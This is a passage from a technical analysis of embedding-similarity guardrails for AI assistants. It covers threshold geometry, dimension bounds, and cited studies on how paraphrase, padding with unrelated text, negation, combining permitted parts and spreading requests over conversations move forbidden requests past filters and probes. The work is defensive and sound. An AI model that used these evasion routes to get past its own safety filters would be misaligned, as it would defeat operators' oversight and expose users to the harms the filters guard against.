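Texts are not spread evenly over the sphere. If they were, the filter would be useless, because the cap covers a vanishing fraction of the sphere. E5-small-v2's developers say its similarity scores lie mostly between 0.7 and 1. They attribute this to a low "temperature" in training, a setting that makes small differences in similarity count for a lot. GiliGold, who used an encoder with the same setting, posted scores of 0.79 for "armadillo" and "read", 0.84 for "glass" and "smelly", and 0.85 for "beautiful" and "wound" in *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*. On that encoder, a cap with t = 0.8 around "glass" would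 contain "smelly".

### Crowding around a common direction

Researchers call this crowding anisotropy. Each embedding can be split into an average vector μ, which all texts share, and a remainder specific to the text. The average similarity between random texts is then |μ|². If the remainders are roughly at right angles to μ, the rescaling that Kim and colleagues used for their safe and unsafe pairs gives the similarity between two texts' remainders. The table applies this rescaling to a threshold of 0.8. It uses the average similarities between random pairs that Parupudi measured on seven datasets in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026).

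| Encoder | Average similarity of random pairs | What 0.8 requires of the remainders | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.80 | 37° |
| BGE-base | 0.316 | 0.71 | 45° |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.34 | 70° |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | Nothing: a typical random pair passes | – |

Crowding is one reason no single threshold suits every encoder. The Hugging Face notes for an early BGE encoder give its score range as about 0.6 to 1 and advise users to choose a threshold based on their own data, "such as 0.8, 0.85, or even 0.9". The later model card, Hugging Face's *bge base en*, recommends version 1.5, which reduces the crowding.

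Researchers disagree about whether newer encoders still have the crowding problem. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports it in language models that read characters and in models for images and audio, and argues that the statistics of language alone can't explain it. Parupudi, however, classes ten of 19 encoders as well spread, including most of those trained specifically to produce embeddings. But Parupudi judges spread by how much of the variation is in a single coordinate, so an encoder can pass and still give every text a large shared component. E5-large, for example, is one of the ten despite its average of 0.696.

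Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, examined the shared component directly and found it large in many current encoders and nearly the same across languages. Among the five encoders they studied most closely, the length of μ ranged from 0.19 for MiniLM-L6 to 0.85 for an E5 model. Their wider panel of 38 can't show how common a large μ is, because they deliberately added encoders that have one. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) treated each entry in an encoder's vocabulary as a separate text and found average similarities of 0.74 for e5-base and 0.42 for sentence-t5-base. Crowding therefore remains a problem for fixed thresholds with some widely used encoders, regardless of how their variation is spread.

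The available repairs do little for accuracy. Removing the shared direction raised average benchmark scores by at most 0.7 percentage points in the five encoders that Ren and colleagues studied closely, and a more aggressive correction that equalises all directions lowered the scores of all five. Those benchmarks mostly measure whether the ordering is correct, so they would not show whether thresholds transfer better between encoders, which is a likely benefit. Replacing cosine with another formula also helps little. On well-spread encoders, the best alternative Parupudi tried improved the rank correlation with human labels by only 0.001 on average.

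### How many caps does a concept need?

Texts also vary in far fewer ways than the length of an embedding suggests. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying within the set. A curved sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, although it sits in three-dimensional space. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, estimated it for 10,000 passages from Wikipedia by comparing each text's distance to its nearest neighbour, r₁, with its distance to the second nearest, r₂. In a set of dimension m,

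P(r₂/r₁ > x) = x^(−m)

In two dimensions, a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically 41% further away than its nearest, and in 40 dimensions it is less than 2% further. The estimated dimension of the small E5 encoder's embeddings was 38 or 42, depending on the prefix added to each text. Across all the embedding models and prompts, the estimates ranged from 11 to 81, in spaces of up to 4,096 dimensions. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) cites earlier work on single words, whose embeddings similarly form clusters and lower-dimensional surfaces.

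The number of caps needed to cover a concept depends on this smaller dimension. Suppose the concept fills a ball of radius R in m dimensions, and each stored example covers a ball of radius r. Volume grows as the m-th power of the radius, so the operator needs at least (R/r)^m examples. For an upper limit, keep adding examples that are at least r away from all earlier ones until no more fit. Every point of the concept is then within r of some example. Balls of radius r/2 around the examples don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius R + r/2. The smallest sufficient number N therefore satisfies

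(R/r)^m ≤ N ≤ (1 + 2R/r)^m

Covering a concept twice as wide as a cap takes between 4 and 25 caps in two dimensions, at least 1,024 in ten, and at least a trillion in 40.

Raising the threshold to spare permitted texts increases the number of examples needed, because each example covers a smaller cap. Moving from 0.65 to 0.85, both of which appear in WSO2's guidance, shrinks a cap's straight-line radius from 0.84 to 0.55. This multiplies the minimum number of examples by about 70 in ten dimensions and about 20 million in 40.

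These figures are not forecasts for a real policy. A single forbidden concept may vary in fewer ways than Wikipedia does, although the unsafe categories in Park and colleagues' tests were fairly broad. The estimates also describe the spacing of near neighbours, and the dimension could differ at the scale of a whole cap. Most importantly, N counts the caps needed to cover every point, including points that no text maps to. An operator who only wants to catch common phrasings can use far fewer.

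### What if the operator may choose the encoder?

So far the encoder has been fixed, and the caps had to fit its arrangement of texts. That arrangement is partly an accident of training. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simple linear models and proved that the cosine similarities of their learned embeddings can be arbitrary, and in some cases are not even unique. For example, suppose a model predicts how much a user will like a film from the dot product of a user vector and a film vector. Tripling the first number in every film vector and dividing the first number in every user vector by three leaves all predictions unchanged. But it moves two films at (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (3, 1) and (3, −1), which raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.8.

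Encoders trained directly on cosine similarity don't have this freedom, so the result is only a caution for them. Their scores still reflect what their developers counted as a matching pair, such as a question and its answer, and not an operator's policy.

If an operator could choose any encoder, a similarity threshold could bound any forbidden concept exactly. The encoder would map each text to a single number, +1 if the text is forbidden and −1 if it is permitted. With any forbidden text stored as the prototype, every forbidden text would have a cosine similarity of 1 to it and every permitted text −1, so a threshold of 0 would separate them. But building that encoder is the same task as building a perfect classifier for the concept.

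So a similarity threshold can describe any concept if nothing restricts the encoder. In most products, the encoder is restricted because the supplier fixed it before the operator named the concept. Training an encoder for the concept removes that restriction but introduces another, because the training set is finite. For any text outside the set, one encoder that fits all the labels places it with the forbidden texts and another places it with the permitted ones, so the labels alone don't determine which encoder is right.

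Encoders that accept instructions fall in between, since the user can describe the task before the encoder computes an embedding. Tsukagoshi and Sasano gave one such encoder, gte-Qwen2, a description of each of five classification tasks, including detecting toxic comments. A classifier trained on just the first two numbers of its embeddings averaged 76.3, against 75.7 for one trained on all 1,024 numbers from E5-large. Gte-Qwen2 is also a much larger model, so the instructions may not fully explain this result.

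### One encoder for every possible deny list

How many different concepts can one fixed encoder serve? Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked the equivalent question about search engines, and their 2026 revision contains a neat answer. In terms of filters, there are n texts with unit embeddings v₁, …, vₙ, and a deny list is any set of k of them. The encoder serves a list S with margin γ if some unit prototype u_S gives every text in S a score at least 2γ higher than every text outside it. If the encoder serves all possible lists, the number of dimensions d must satisfy

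d ≥ log(n choose k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

The proof takes two different lists, S and T. Some text i is only in S and some text j is only in T. The prototype for S scores i at least 2γ above j, and the prototype for T does the reverse. Adding the two inequalities gives

(u_S − u_T) · (vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 4γ

Two unit vectors are at most 2 apart, so the prototypes must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the prototypes therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes gives (n choose k) · γ^d ≤ (1 + γ)^d, which rearranges to the bound.

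With 1,000 texts, lists of 100 and a margin of 0.1, there are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ lists, and the bound is 135 dimensions. In fact, no number of dimensions would be enough. A margin of 0.1 would put the average forbidden embedding at least 0.2 from the average permitted one for every list. But the mean squared distance between those averages over all lists is at most n²/(k(n − k)(n − 1)), or 0.0111, whose square root is 0.105. The largest margin that all the lists could share is therefore about 0.053.

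The theorem barely constrains an operator with a single deny list. Its proof works for any collection of M lists of equal size, with log M in place of log(n choose k), so the bound for one list is zero. For a vendor with a million customers, each with a different list, the bound is 6 dimensions at a margin of 0.1. The theorem also allows only one prototype per list, whereas a guardrail can store all 100 texts. Weller and colleagues say that their result does not necessarily extend to models with several vectors per text, and that they have no bound for systems that are allowed some mistakes.

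They also consider the case where all lists must share one threshold. The lists and texts form a grid with a row for each deny list and a column for each text. An entry is 1 if the list forbids the text and 0 otherwise. The grid's globally thresholdable rank is the smallest number of dimensions in which dot products between prototypes and texts can put every 1 above a single threshold and every 0 below it. A grid with one row has rank 1, as the +1 and −1 encoder shows. Allowing each row its own threshold saves at most one dimension. With either shared or separate thresholds, the number of dimensions needed is within one of the grid's sign rank, which is the smallest rank of any table of numbers that is positive at every 1 and negative at every 0. *What relations are reliably embeddable in Euclidean space?* (2019) contains a similar result for networks of related items.

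Bangachev and colleagues cite older proofs that the sign rank for all lists of k texts out of n is exactly 2k + 1 when n is at least 3k + 1. Representing every list of 100 texts out of 1,000 therefore requires at least 200 dimensions, however small the margin. The embedding model text-embedding-3-small has 1,536 dimensions, well above that minimum.

### Is dimension the practical barrier?

Bangachev and colleagues wrote their May 2026 paper partly as a reply, and asked why search over billions of documents works so well with only about a thousand dimensions. Their main theorem is that, for n texts, a number of dimensions proportional to (log n)/m² is enough to get nearly the margin m, where m is the best margin possible with unlimited dimensions. For all lists of k texts, the best margin is about 1/(2√k), and on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions are necessary and sufficient to reach a margin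 of that order. For a given k, multiplying the number of texts by a thousand therefore adds only a fixed number of dimensions.

Weller and colleagues also ran an experiment without language, adjusting the vectors directly to fit every pair of documents. The number of dimensions they needed kept rising with the number of documents, and they extrapolated that 4,096 dimensions would fail beyond about 250 million documents. But Bangachev and colleagues repeated the test with a different training objective and needed close to the theoretical minimum of 5 dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents, so much of the apparent barrier came from the training method.

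*Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) constructs a family of patterns for which the number of dimensions any single-vector encoder needs grows exponentially with the size of the pattern. This is compatible with the reply, because the best possible margin for such patterns must be tiny. It is unknown whether any safety policy resembles these patterns.

The most useful evidence for guardrails comes from *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026). The researchers kept the document embeddings fixed and, for each search query, used the correct answers to calculate a vector that ranked the documents as well as possible. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents. Encoders that had to produce the vector from the query's text rarely retrieved more than half. Extra training helped mainly with the queries used in training.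 On one group of datasets, a Qwen3 encoder reached 98% on those queries and 25% on new ones.

So for a filter, a cap that separates known forbidden texts from known permitted ones may well exist, but encoding a sentence that describes the policy gives a prototype somewhere else. An operator with labelled examples can calculate a better prototype. But each vector in that test had 768 or 2,560 adjustable numbers and usually only a few relevant documents to fit, so the vectors' success is no evidence that the next forbidden text would land inside the cap.

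## Why do rewording, padding and combination carry a text across the threshold?

A customer who rewords a request for peanut brittle, or adds a soup recipe to the same message, changes the message's embedding. The request is still forbidden, but the filter now measures similarity from a different point. Simple geometry gives a good idea of how far that point can move, and tests of real encoders show where that estimate is inaccurate.

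### Rewording

A filter is invariant under paraphrase if it reaches the same decision on a text and on every rewording that keeps the meaning. For a deny filter with score s and threshold τ, every text x and every paraphrase x′ of it must satisfy

s(x) ≥ τ exactly when s(x′) ≥ τ.

If a policy depends only on meaning, a filter that bounds the forbidden concept must give the same verdict on any two texts that mean the same thing. Passing this test is only weak evidence that a filter bounds the concept, though, because a filter that blocks everything also passes.

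If a text lies at angle θ from the prototype and its paraphrase lies at angle δ from the text, the paraphrase is at most θ + δ from the prototype. In the earlier example, the request for peanut butter fudge scored 0.71, an angle of about 45 degrees, and the threshold of 0.47 corresponds to about 62 degrees. Any paraphrase within 17 degrees of the request, a similarity of at least 0.96, is therefore certain to stay blocked.

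Ordinary paraphrases often fall short of that. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example of two headlines about polar bears and obesity. Human raters scored them 0.96 out of 1 for similarity of meaning, while nine encoders gave them cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.95.

The 17 degrees apply to the worst case, in which the paraphrase moves directly away from the prototype. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random move is nearly at right angles to that direction, and the new score is roughly the old one multiplied by cos δ. A paraphrase with a similarity of 0.82 to the fudge request would then score about 0.58 and stay blocked. This fits API7's results, in which every encoder caught all the near paraphrases. But a request that starts just above the threshold has less margin, and someone who tries twenty wordings needs only one to score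 below it.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested paraphrases on six guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe. They had a small language model paraphrase answers from a hate-speech dataset, then used the same model to discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. Each guard model scored each original answer and its paraphrases for safety, from 0 to 1. The researchers counted a "label flip" if at least one paraphrase scored on the other side of 0.5 from the original.

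Paraphrasing flipped the label of 36% to 75% of the answers that a guard model had confidently rated unsafe (a score of 0.25 or less), depending on the model, compared with fewer than 1% of those rated confidently safe. The first range probably overstates the problem, because an answer counted as flipped if even one of its paraphrases changed the label, and some paraphrases changed the meaning. For example, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", which would let in anyone with permission, and the safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. Round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% also suggest that some models had rated few answers confidently unsafe.

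Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard model to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score, choosing a lower target score whenever a few paraphrases looked much safer than the rest. This reduced the variation between paraphrases by about 58%, and accuracy on a separate safety benchmark rose by about 2.5% on average. Using the mean of the paraphrases' scores as the target also produced few flips, but mainly by pushing scores towards "safe", and accuracy fell. With some models, it left no answers in the confidently unsafe group.

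The improvement carried over only partly to styles the models had not seen in training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. All six models flipped fewer of their confident "unsafe" verdicts than before, but three flipped more of their confident "safe" ones.

These rates describe guard models, which are trained classifiers rather than similarity filters. An encoder may be steadier under paraphrase, because developers often train encoders to place texts with similar meanings close together. But it may be less steady on the distinctions that matter to a particular policy, which its developers had no reason to teach it. Either way, a low flip rate on sampled paraphrases gives less assurance than a certificate covering a whole region of paraphrases.

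### Added keywords and a change of language

In *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi compared two filters meant to keep people from using a Japanese export-control assistant for anything else. Both filters used the same embeddings. The first, an allow filter, measured each question's similarity to a single prototype, the average (or centroid) of 86 genuine export-control questions. The second was a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap between two groups. It was trained on the same 86 questions and 86 off-topic ones. The team also used all 172 questions to choose the centroid filter's threshold.

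They then added one to five random export-control terms to each of 336 other questions that the filters should refuse. The table shows the share each filter refused.

| Encoder | Centroid, 1 term | Centroid, 5 terms | Support vector machine, 1 term | Support vector machine, 5 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 99% | 100% | 98% | 51% |
| Japanese BERT | 71% | 58% | 96% | 64% |
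| bge-m3 | 71% | 29% | 97% | 70% |
| Japanese–English Sentence-BERT | 78% | 20% | 89% | 57% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 55% | 9% | 98% | 68% |

Rzepka and colleagues' conclusion that the centroid filter is more robust than the support vector machine holds only with the first encoder. With the other four, the support vector machine refused more of these questions at every number of added terms, and the centroid filter's refusal rate fell as low as 9%.

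The team attributes the exception to genuine questions forming a tight cluster in that encoder's space, so that any added words, even relevant ones, move a question away from the centre. If so, a genuine question that names several controlled products might also be refused. The team reports no refusal rate for genuine questions, and a filter that refused everything would have scored 100% on this test. The threshold was presumably not that strict, because the team chose it for accuracy on a set in which half the questions were genuine. But those questions were short and contained no added terms.

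The second test used English translations of 34 off-topic questions, with no added terms. The centroid filter refused between 79% and 100% of them, depending on the encoder, and the support vector machine refused at least 97%. With an encoder made only for Japanese, both filters refused every question. That result need not mean the encoder can process English, because an allow filter refuses any text that looks unfamiliar. A deny filter lets unfamiliar text through, which is why API7's English deny list missed more forbidden attempts when they were in Chinese.

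### Padding as averaging

The added export-control terms pulled off-topic questions towards a permitted centre. With a deny filter, unrelated text pulls a forbidden request away from a forbidden one. Suppose a customer planning a dinner asks for peanut brittle and lentil soup in one message. Let t be the embedding of the brittle request, f the embedding of the soup request and p the prototype, all of length 1. If the encoder simply averaged the two parts, with weight w on the brittle, the similarity of the whole message to the prototype would be

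[w(t · p) + (1 − w)(f · p)] / √(w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)(t · f))

The numerator is the weighted average of the two scores. The denominator is the length of the averaged vector, which is less than 1 whenever the parts point in different directions.

Suppose the brittle request has a similarity of 0.85 to the prototype, the soup request has a similarity of 0.10, and their similarity to each other is 0.20. With equal weights, the numerator is 0.475 and the denominator is √0.6 ≈ 0.775, so the message scores 0.61. That is below WSO2's default threshold of 0.65, although the customer is still asking for peanut brittle. If the soup request makes up three quarters of the message, the score falls to 0.34.

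The subject of the extra text matters as much as its length. If the customer had instead added a request for almond brittle, whose similarity to both the peanut request and the prototype was 0.60, the equal mix would score 0.81.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, prove a general version of this result. Take k parts with equal weight and an average similarity of s̄ between them. The average similarity between the whole and its parts is then

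√((1 + (k − 1)s̄) / k)

For ten parts, this gives 0.85 if s̄ is 0.7, but 0.53 if s̄ is 0.2. A long text therefore stays fairly close to each of its sentences only if it keeps to one subject.

The theorem assumes plain averaging, so the researchers also tested an encoder that reads the whole text at once. They joined ten sentences from scientific papers and compared the embedding of the joined text with those of the sentences. The sentences were consecutive, from different parts of a paper, or chosen at random. The more varied they were, the further their embeddings tended to be from that of the joined text (rank correlation 0.88).

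### How real encoders depart from a plain average

A similarity of 0.10 for unrelated text is too low for encoders whose embeddings cluster around a common direction. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that the average similarity between random Reddit comments was 0.11 with the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 and 0.52 with BGE-base. If the soup request had a similarity of 0.52 to both the brittle request and the prototype, an equal mix would score 0.79 instead of 0.61. The higher score does not make BGE-base safer, because its threshold has to be higher too.

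Some encoders place longer texts closer together. Liu and Shu cut 20,000 comments to their first 10 words, then their first 20, and so on up to 150. With BGE-base, the average similarity between comments rose from 0.45 at 10 words to 0.61 at 150. With all-mpnet-base-v2, it stayed between 0.13 and 0.15. The first 150 words of a comment usually cover more than its first 10, so this test does not fully separate the effect of length from that of variety, which Gao and colleagues consider the main cause of such crowding. Either way, with an encoder like BGE-base, long harmless messages may score higher than short ones while padding lowers the scores of forbidden requests. A threshold chosen on short messages may therefore block long harmless messages and let padded forbidden requests through.

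The position of padding also affects similarity. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted meaningless placeholder text at the beginning, middle or end of documents and compared the new embedding with the original. The table shows the average similarity when the placeholder made up a fifth of the resulting text, with encoders grouped by how they represent word order.

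| Method of representing word order | Placeholder at the beginning | Placeholder at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| Rotary positions | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| Linear biases | 0.981 | 0.999 |

If the placeholder had a similarity of 0.20 to the document, plain averaging would predict about 0.97 in every cell. The first two groups showed close to that for text at the end, but text at the beginning lowered similarity far more. Text in either place hardly changed the third group's scores.

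Averaging is still a fair approximation if earlier sentences get more weight. Lee and colleagues rebuilt each document's embedding as a weighted sum of its sentences' embeddings, and the sum accounted for 88% of the variation on average. Earlier sentences tended to have larger weights even after the researchers shuffled the sentences, so writers' habit of putting important information first does not explain the pattern.

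The bias also appears in text-embedding-3-large, an encoder that guardrail vendors use. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports that, on one dataset, the encoder's average similarity between a whole text and its beginning was 0.87, compared with 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end. A peanut request at the end of a message could therefore affect the score less than the same request at the start.

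A passage's language, as well as its position, can affect how well an embedding represents it. Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, joined three to six Wikipedia articles in every possible order and embedded each result with two multilingual encoders. The first article was represented best. English articles kept much of their influence in later positions, while German, Italian, Korean and Hindi ones lost more.

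Developers can reduce position bias. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained eight models on documents whose relevant passages were all at the beginning, all in the middle, all at the end, or divided evenly among the three positions. Models trained on a single position came to favour it, while the even division cut sensitivity to position by 56% to 87%. An operator with a frozen encoder can't apply this remedy, but Schuhmacher and colleagues reduced one encoder's bias without retraining by adjusting how it distributes attention over a text. Neither remedy prevents dilution, because an encoder that weighted the brittle and the soup equally would still give the 0.61 of the original calculation.

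### Scoring each passage separately

An operator can counter dilution by splitting a message into passages, scoring each one and blocking the message if any passage exceeds the threshold. The brittle request then scores 0.85 again, whatever text surrounds it.

The cost is more false alarms, because every passage is another chance for a mistake. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 1% of permitted passages. If the errors are independent, the share of permitted 50-passage texts that it flags is

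1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39%. To bring this down to 1%, the operator would need a threshold that flags only about one permitted passage in 5,000, and such a threshold would also miss more forbidden ones.

Errors within one text are rarely independent. If they cluster, fewer texts are affected, but the same users get false alarms repeatedly. A cook who writes at length about replacing peanuts might have nearly every message blocked, while someone who writes about soup never notices the filter. Whatever the pattern of errors, between 1% and 50% of 50-passage texts will be wrongly flagged.

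Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found the same trade-off with probes used to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations. The researchers trained the probes and set their thresholds on prompts much shorter than the long ones in the final test, which ran to hundreds of thousands of words. The table compares ways of combining the scores from different parts of a prompt.

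| How the probe combines scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Highest average over any ten consecutive tokens | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Highest scores of single tokens | 10% | 0% | 82% |

Averaging failed almost completely on long prompts, as the dilution formula would suggest. Taking the highest scores of single tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model processes) caught every long attack but also flagged most of the harmless prompts, because a long prompt has many tokens that could get an extreme score. The version with ten-token windows nearly solved both problems, so a false-alarm rate as high as the calculated 39% is not inevitable.

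The probe's success on long prompts does not transfer directly to a similarity filter. The probe was trained on labelled attacks and on harmless security questions that resembled them, whereas the operator of a similarity filter can adjust only the prototypes, the passage length and the threshold. The probes also struggled outside the long-prompt test, and most missed deliberately disguised requests much more often.

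### Cancellation and negation

Unrelated text dilutes a score, but text that points away from the prototype can also cancel part of it. If the added text in the earlier equal mix of brittle and soup had a similarity of −0.30 to the prototype instead of 0.10, the formula's numerator would be 0.425 − 0.15, or 0.275, and the message would score 0.36 instead of 0.61.

Strong cancellation of this kind should be uncommon in practice. With BGE-base, for example, random texts have an average similarity of 0.52, so an added text is unlikely to have a negative similarity to the prototype. An added text whose similarity to the prototype is well below that average can still lower the score more than typical filler does.

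In most encoders, negation does not produce such an opposing component. Even if "with peanuts" points towards the prototype, "without peanuts" does not point away from it. In Cao's example of the polar bear headlines, the nine encoders gave the first headline a similarity of 0.93 to 0.97 to its own negation. Eight of them scored the negation as more similar to the headline than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored the two equally.

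That example is more extreme than the general pattern. Cao used a tool to add or remove a negation in thousands of sentences, and compared each negated version with another sentence that human raters had scored for similarity to the original. When the other sentence was nearly equivalent to the original, it was closer to the original than the negated version was in 77% of cases. When it was only roughly equivalent, each was closer about half the time. Negated versions probably stay this close partly because they share almost all their words with the original, while paraphrases replace some of them.

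A deny filter with "satay sauce with peanuts" as an example will probably block a request for satay sauce without peanuts, which the assistant should answer. An allow filter with "cookies without peanuts" as an example will probably pass a request for cookies with peanuts.

Encoders can also fail to capture what a negation applies to. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested two models that embed sounds and their descriptions in one space. In one of them, descriptions that negated different sounds had a similarity of 0.90, nearly as high as that of descriptions that mentioned the same sounds in any arrangement. If a text encoder behaved the same way, "with almonds but no peanuts" and "with peanuts but no almonds" would have almost the same embedding.

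Embeddings often contain information about negation, but cosine similarity captures it poorly. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports that, in an encoder for images and text, adding "not" moved an embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. For vectors of length 1, a move of that size still leaves a similarity of 0.95 between the two versions. A classifier trained on the embeddings could learn to detect movement in that direction, while a threshold around one prototype detects only changes in distance from that prototype. Cao handled negation better without retraining any encoder, by giving more weight to the dimensions that distinguished negations from paraphrases.

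*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead retrains an encoder on examples written by a language model. Having a model process both texts together may also help, but not reliably. In *Reproducing NevIR* (2025), a study of negation in search, most of the tested models failed to account for negation, and GPT-4o, which ranked the candidate texts directly, did best.

### Condemning a claim and making it

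An encoder that ignores "not" is also likely to confuse a claim with its rebuttal. Suppose the recipe assistant must not tell people to treat a peanut allergy at home by eating peanuts. A warning against the practice has to describe it, so the warning will share many words with the forbidden advice.

*Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) measured this confusion in a search task. Each of three encoders received a claim with an instruction to find arguments either for or against it. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of the three, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were about the right claim but took the wrong side. A second model that read the claim and each argument together lowered this only to 38.5%.

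Training the encoder on pairs of opposing arguments reduced the share of wrong-side results to 2%, but made the encoder less sensitive to the subject. On one validation set, arguments on the requested side but about a different claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9% of results. A guardrail encoder trained this way might separate warnings from advice but confuse advice about peanuts with advice about something harmless. Sparacino and colleagues found that a more varied training set reduced this side effect in sufficiently powerful encoders.

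Models stronger than encoders have made the same mistake. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, collected replies that challenged hateful or false statements, often by repeating part of them. GPT-4, the best system they tested, wrongly labelled 9% of the replies to hateful statements as hate speech and 10% of the replies to false ones as misinformation. Some older moderation tools flagged more than 20% of the replies to hateful statements. GPT-4's error rate was 16% on replies where it had also failed to recognise that the writer was only mentioning the harmful words, and 5% on the others. Prompts that explained the difference between using words and mentioning them reduced the errors, and current models may well do better, but a filter that only measures distance to stored examples cannot use such an explanation.

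### Forbidden wholes with permitted parts

A message can be forbidden even when every part of it is allowed, unlike the padded message, where at least one part was forbidden by itself. Suppose the assistant serves some customers who are allergic to peanuts and others who are allergic to sesame. Customers may state their allergies, and the assistant may give out recipes for both peanut brittle and sesame brittle, but it must not give a customer the recipe that contains their allergen.

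Suppose also that a message's score is the sum of a number a for the stated allergy and a number b for the requested recipe. Then

[a(peanut) + b(peanut)] + [a(sesame) + b(sesame)] = [a(peanut) + b(sesame)] + [a(sesame) + b(peanut)]

The left side is the sum of the two forbidden messages' scores, and the right side is the sum of the two permitted messages' scores. Since the sums are equal, the forbidden scores can't both be above a threshold while the permitted scores are both below it.

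Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the averaged vector, so the totals need not be equal, but there is little reason to expect this division to help the guardrail. A peanut allergy and a peanut recipe have more in common than a peanut allergy and a sesame recipe, so the average of the first pair is probably longer. Dividing by a larger number lowers the forbidden message's score.

The operator can get around the equation by storing each forbidden combination as its own prototype. This is practical for two allergies and two recipes, but ten allergies and a thousand recipes make 10,000 combinations to sort into forbidden and permitted. The cap around each forbidden combination must also be small enough to exclude permitted ones that differ by a single word. A real encoder also processes the parts in context and can represent some of the interaction between them. Lee and colleagues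 could account for 88% by adding up sentences, which leaves some room for such interaction but does not show that the remainder contains anything useful to a safety policy.

Test designers use benign confounders to check whether a system has learned the combination or only its parts. A benign confounder is a harmless example made by changing one part of a harmful one. Hateful Memes, a benchmark Facebook released in 2020, includes benign confounders for captioned pictures. A caption about someone's smell may be friendly over a picture of roses and insulting over a picture of a skunk, so a system can't tell which meme is insulting from the caption or the picture alone.

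Scoring each passage separately, the remedy for padding, makes forbidden combinations harder to detect. If the allergy is in the first passage and the recipe request is in the fifth, no single passage contains the forbidden combination. Overlapping passages help only if the two parts are close together. An operator who wants protection against both padding and combination has to score the whole message as well as its passages, and accept false alarms from both kinds of scoring.

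### Pieces spread over several requests

The parts can arrive in separate messages. A customer might ask for an almond brittle recipe on Monday and, in a new conversation on Tuesday, ask whether peanuts take as long to roast as almonds. Each answer is harmless, but together they come close to a recipe for peanut brittle. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that someone who knows how the pieces fit together can assemble a forbidden result from permitted answers. No filter that judges each exchange on its own can prevent this without also refusing many harmless requests. This argument does not depend on embeddings, nor does the paper's proof that filtering by meaning is undecidable for texts that describe programs.

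Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the matter as a security problem, with measures such as access controls and user monitoring. Monitoring can cover a single conversation or everything an account has requested. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a detector for single conversations. It keeps a memory of 128 numbers and updates it throughout the conversation, so an early message can affect how it classifies a later one. The memory starts from zero in each new conversation, however, so this detector alone would not connect requests made in separate conversations.

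Whole conversations are hard to judge even for trained classifiers. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on conversations that began innocently and became malicious over several turns, and on similar conversations that stayed harmless. The ten-token probe, which did so well on long prompts, missed 26% of the malicious conversations and flagged 11% of the harmless ones. Another probe missed only 5% but flagged 75% of the harmless ones.

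A similarity filter would face the earlier problems on a larger scale. If the operator embeds the customer's whole history as one text, everything else the customer has asked dilutes the two questions about brittle. If the filter scores each question separately and keeps the highest score, it never scores the two together. It could score every pair of questions, but a history of 200 questions contains 19,900 pairs, so even a false-alarm rate of one pair in 10,000 would produce about two false alarms for each such customer.

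## What does open-set recognition theory guarantee?

Nobody can list every forbidden request in advance, so a guardrail has to classify texts unlike any its operator stored. Open-set recognition is the branch of machine learning that studies this problem, in which a classifier learns some classes from examples and later receives inputs from other classes. Its main theorems limit how far from those examples the classifier can keep applying a label. How useful that limit is to a similarity filter depends on whether the stored examples are forbidden or permitted.

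### Openness and open space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues formalised the problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), working with images. One of their examples is a classifier that separates dogs from frogs and birds with a flat boundary. It would probably label a raccoon a dog, however little the raccoon resembled the dogs in the training set, because nothing limits how far the dog side of the boundary extends.

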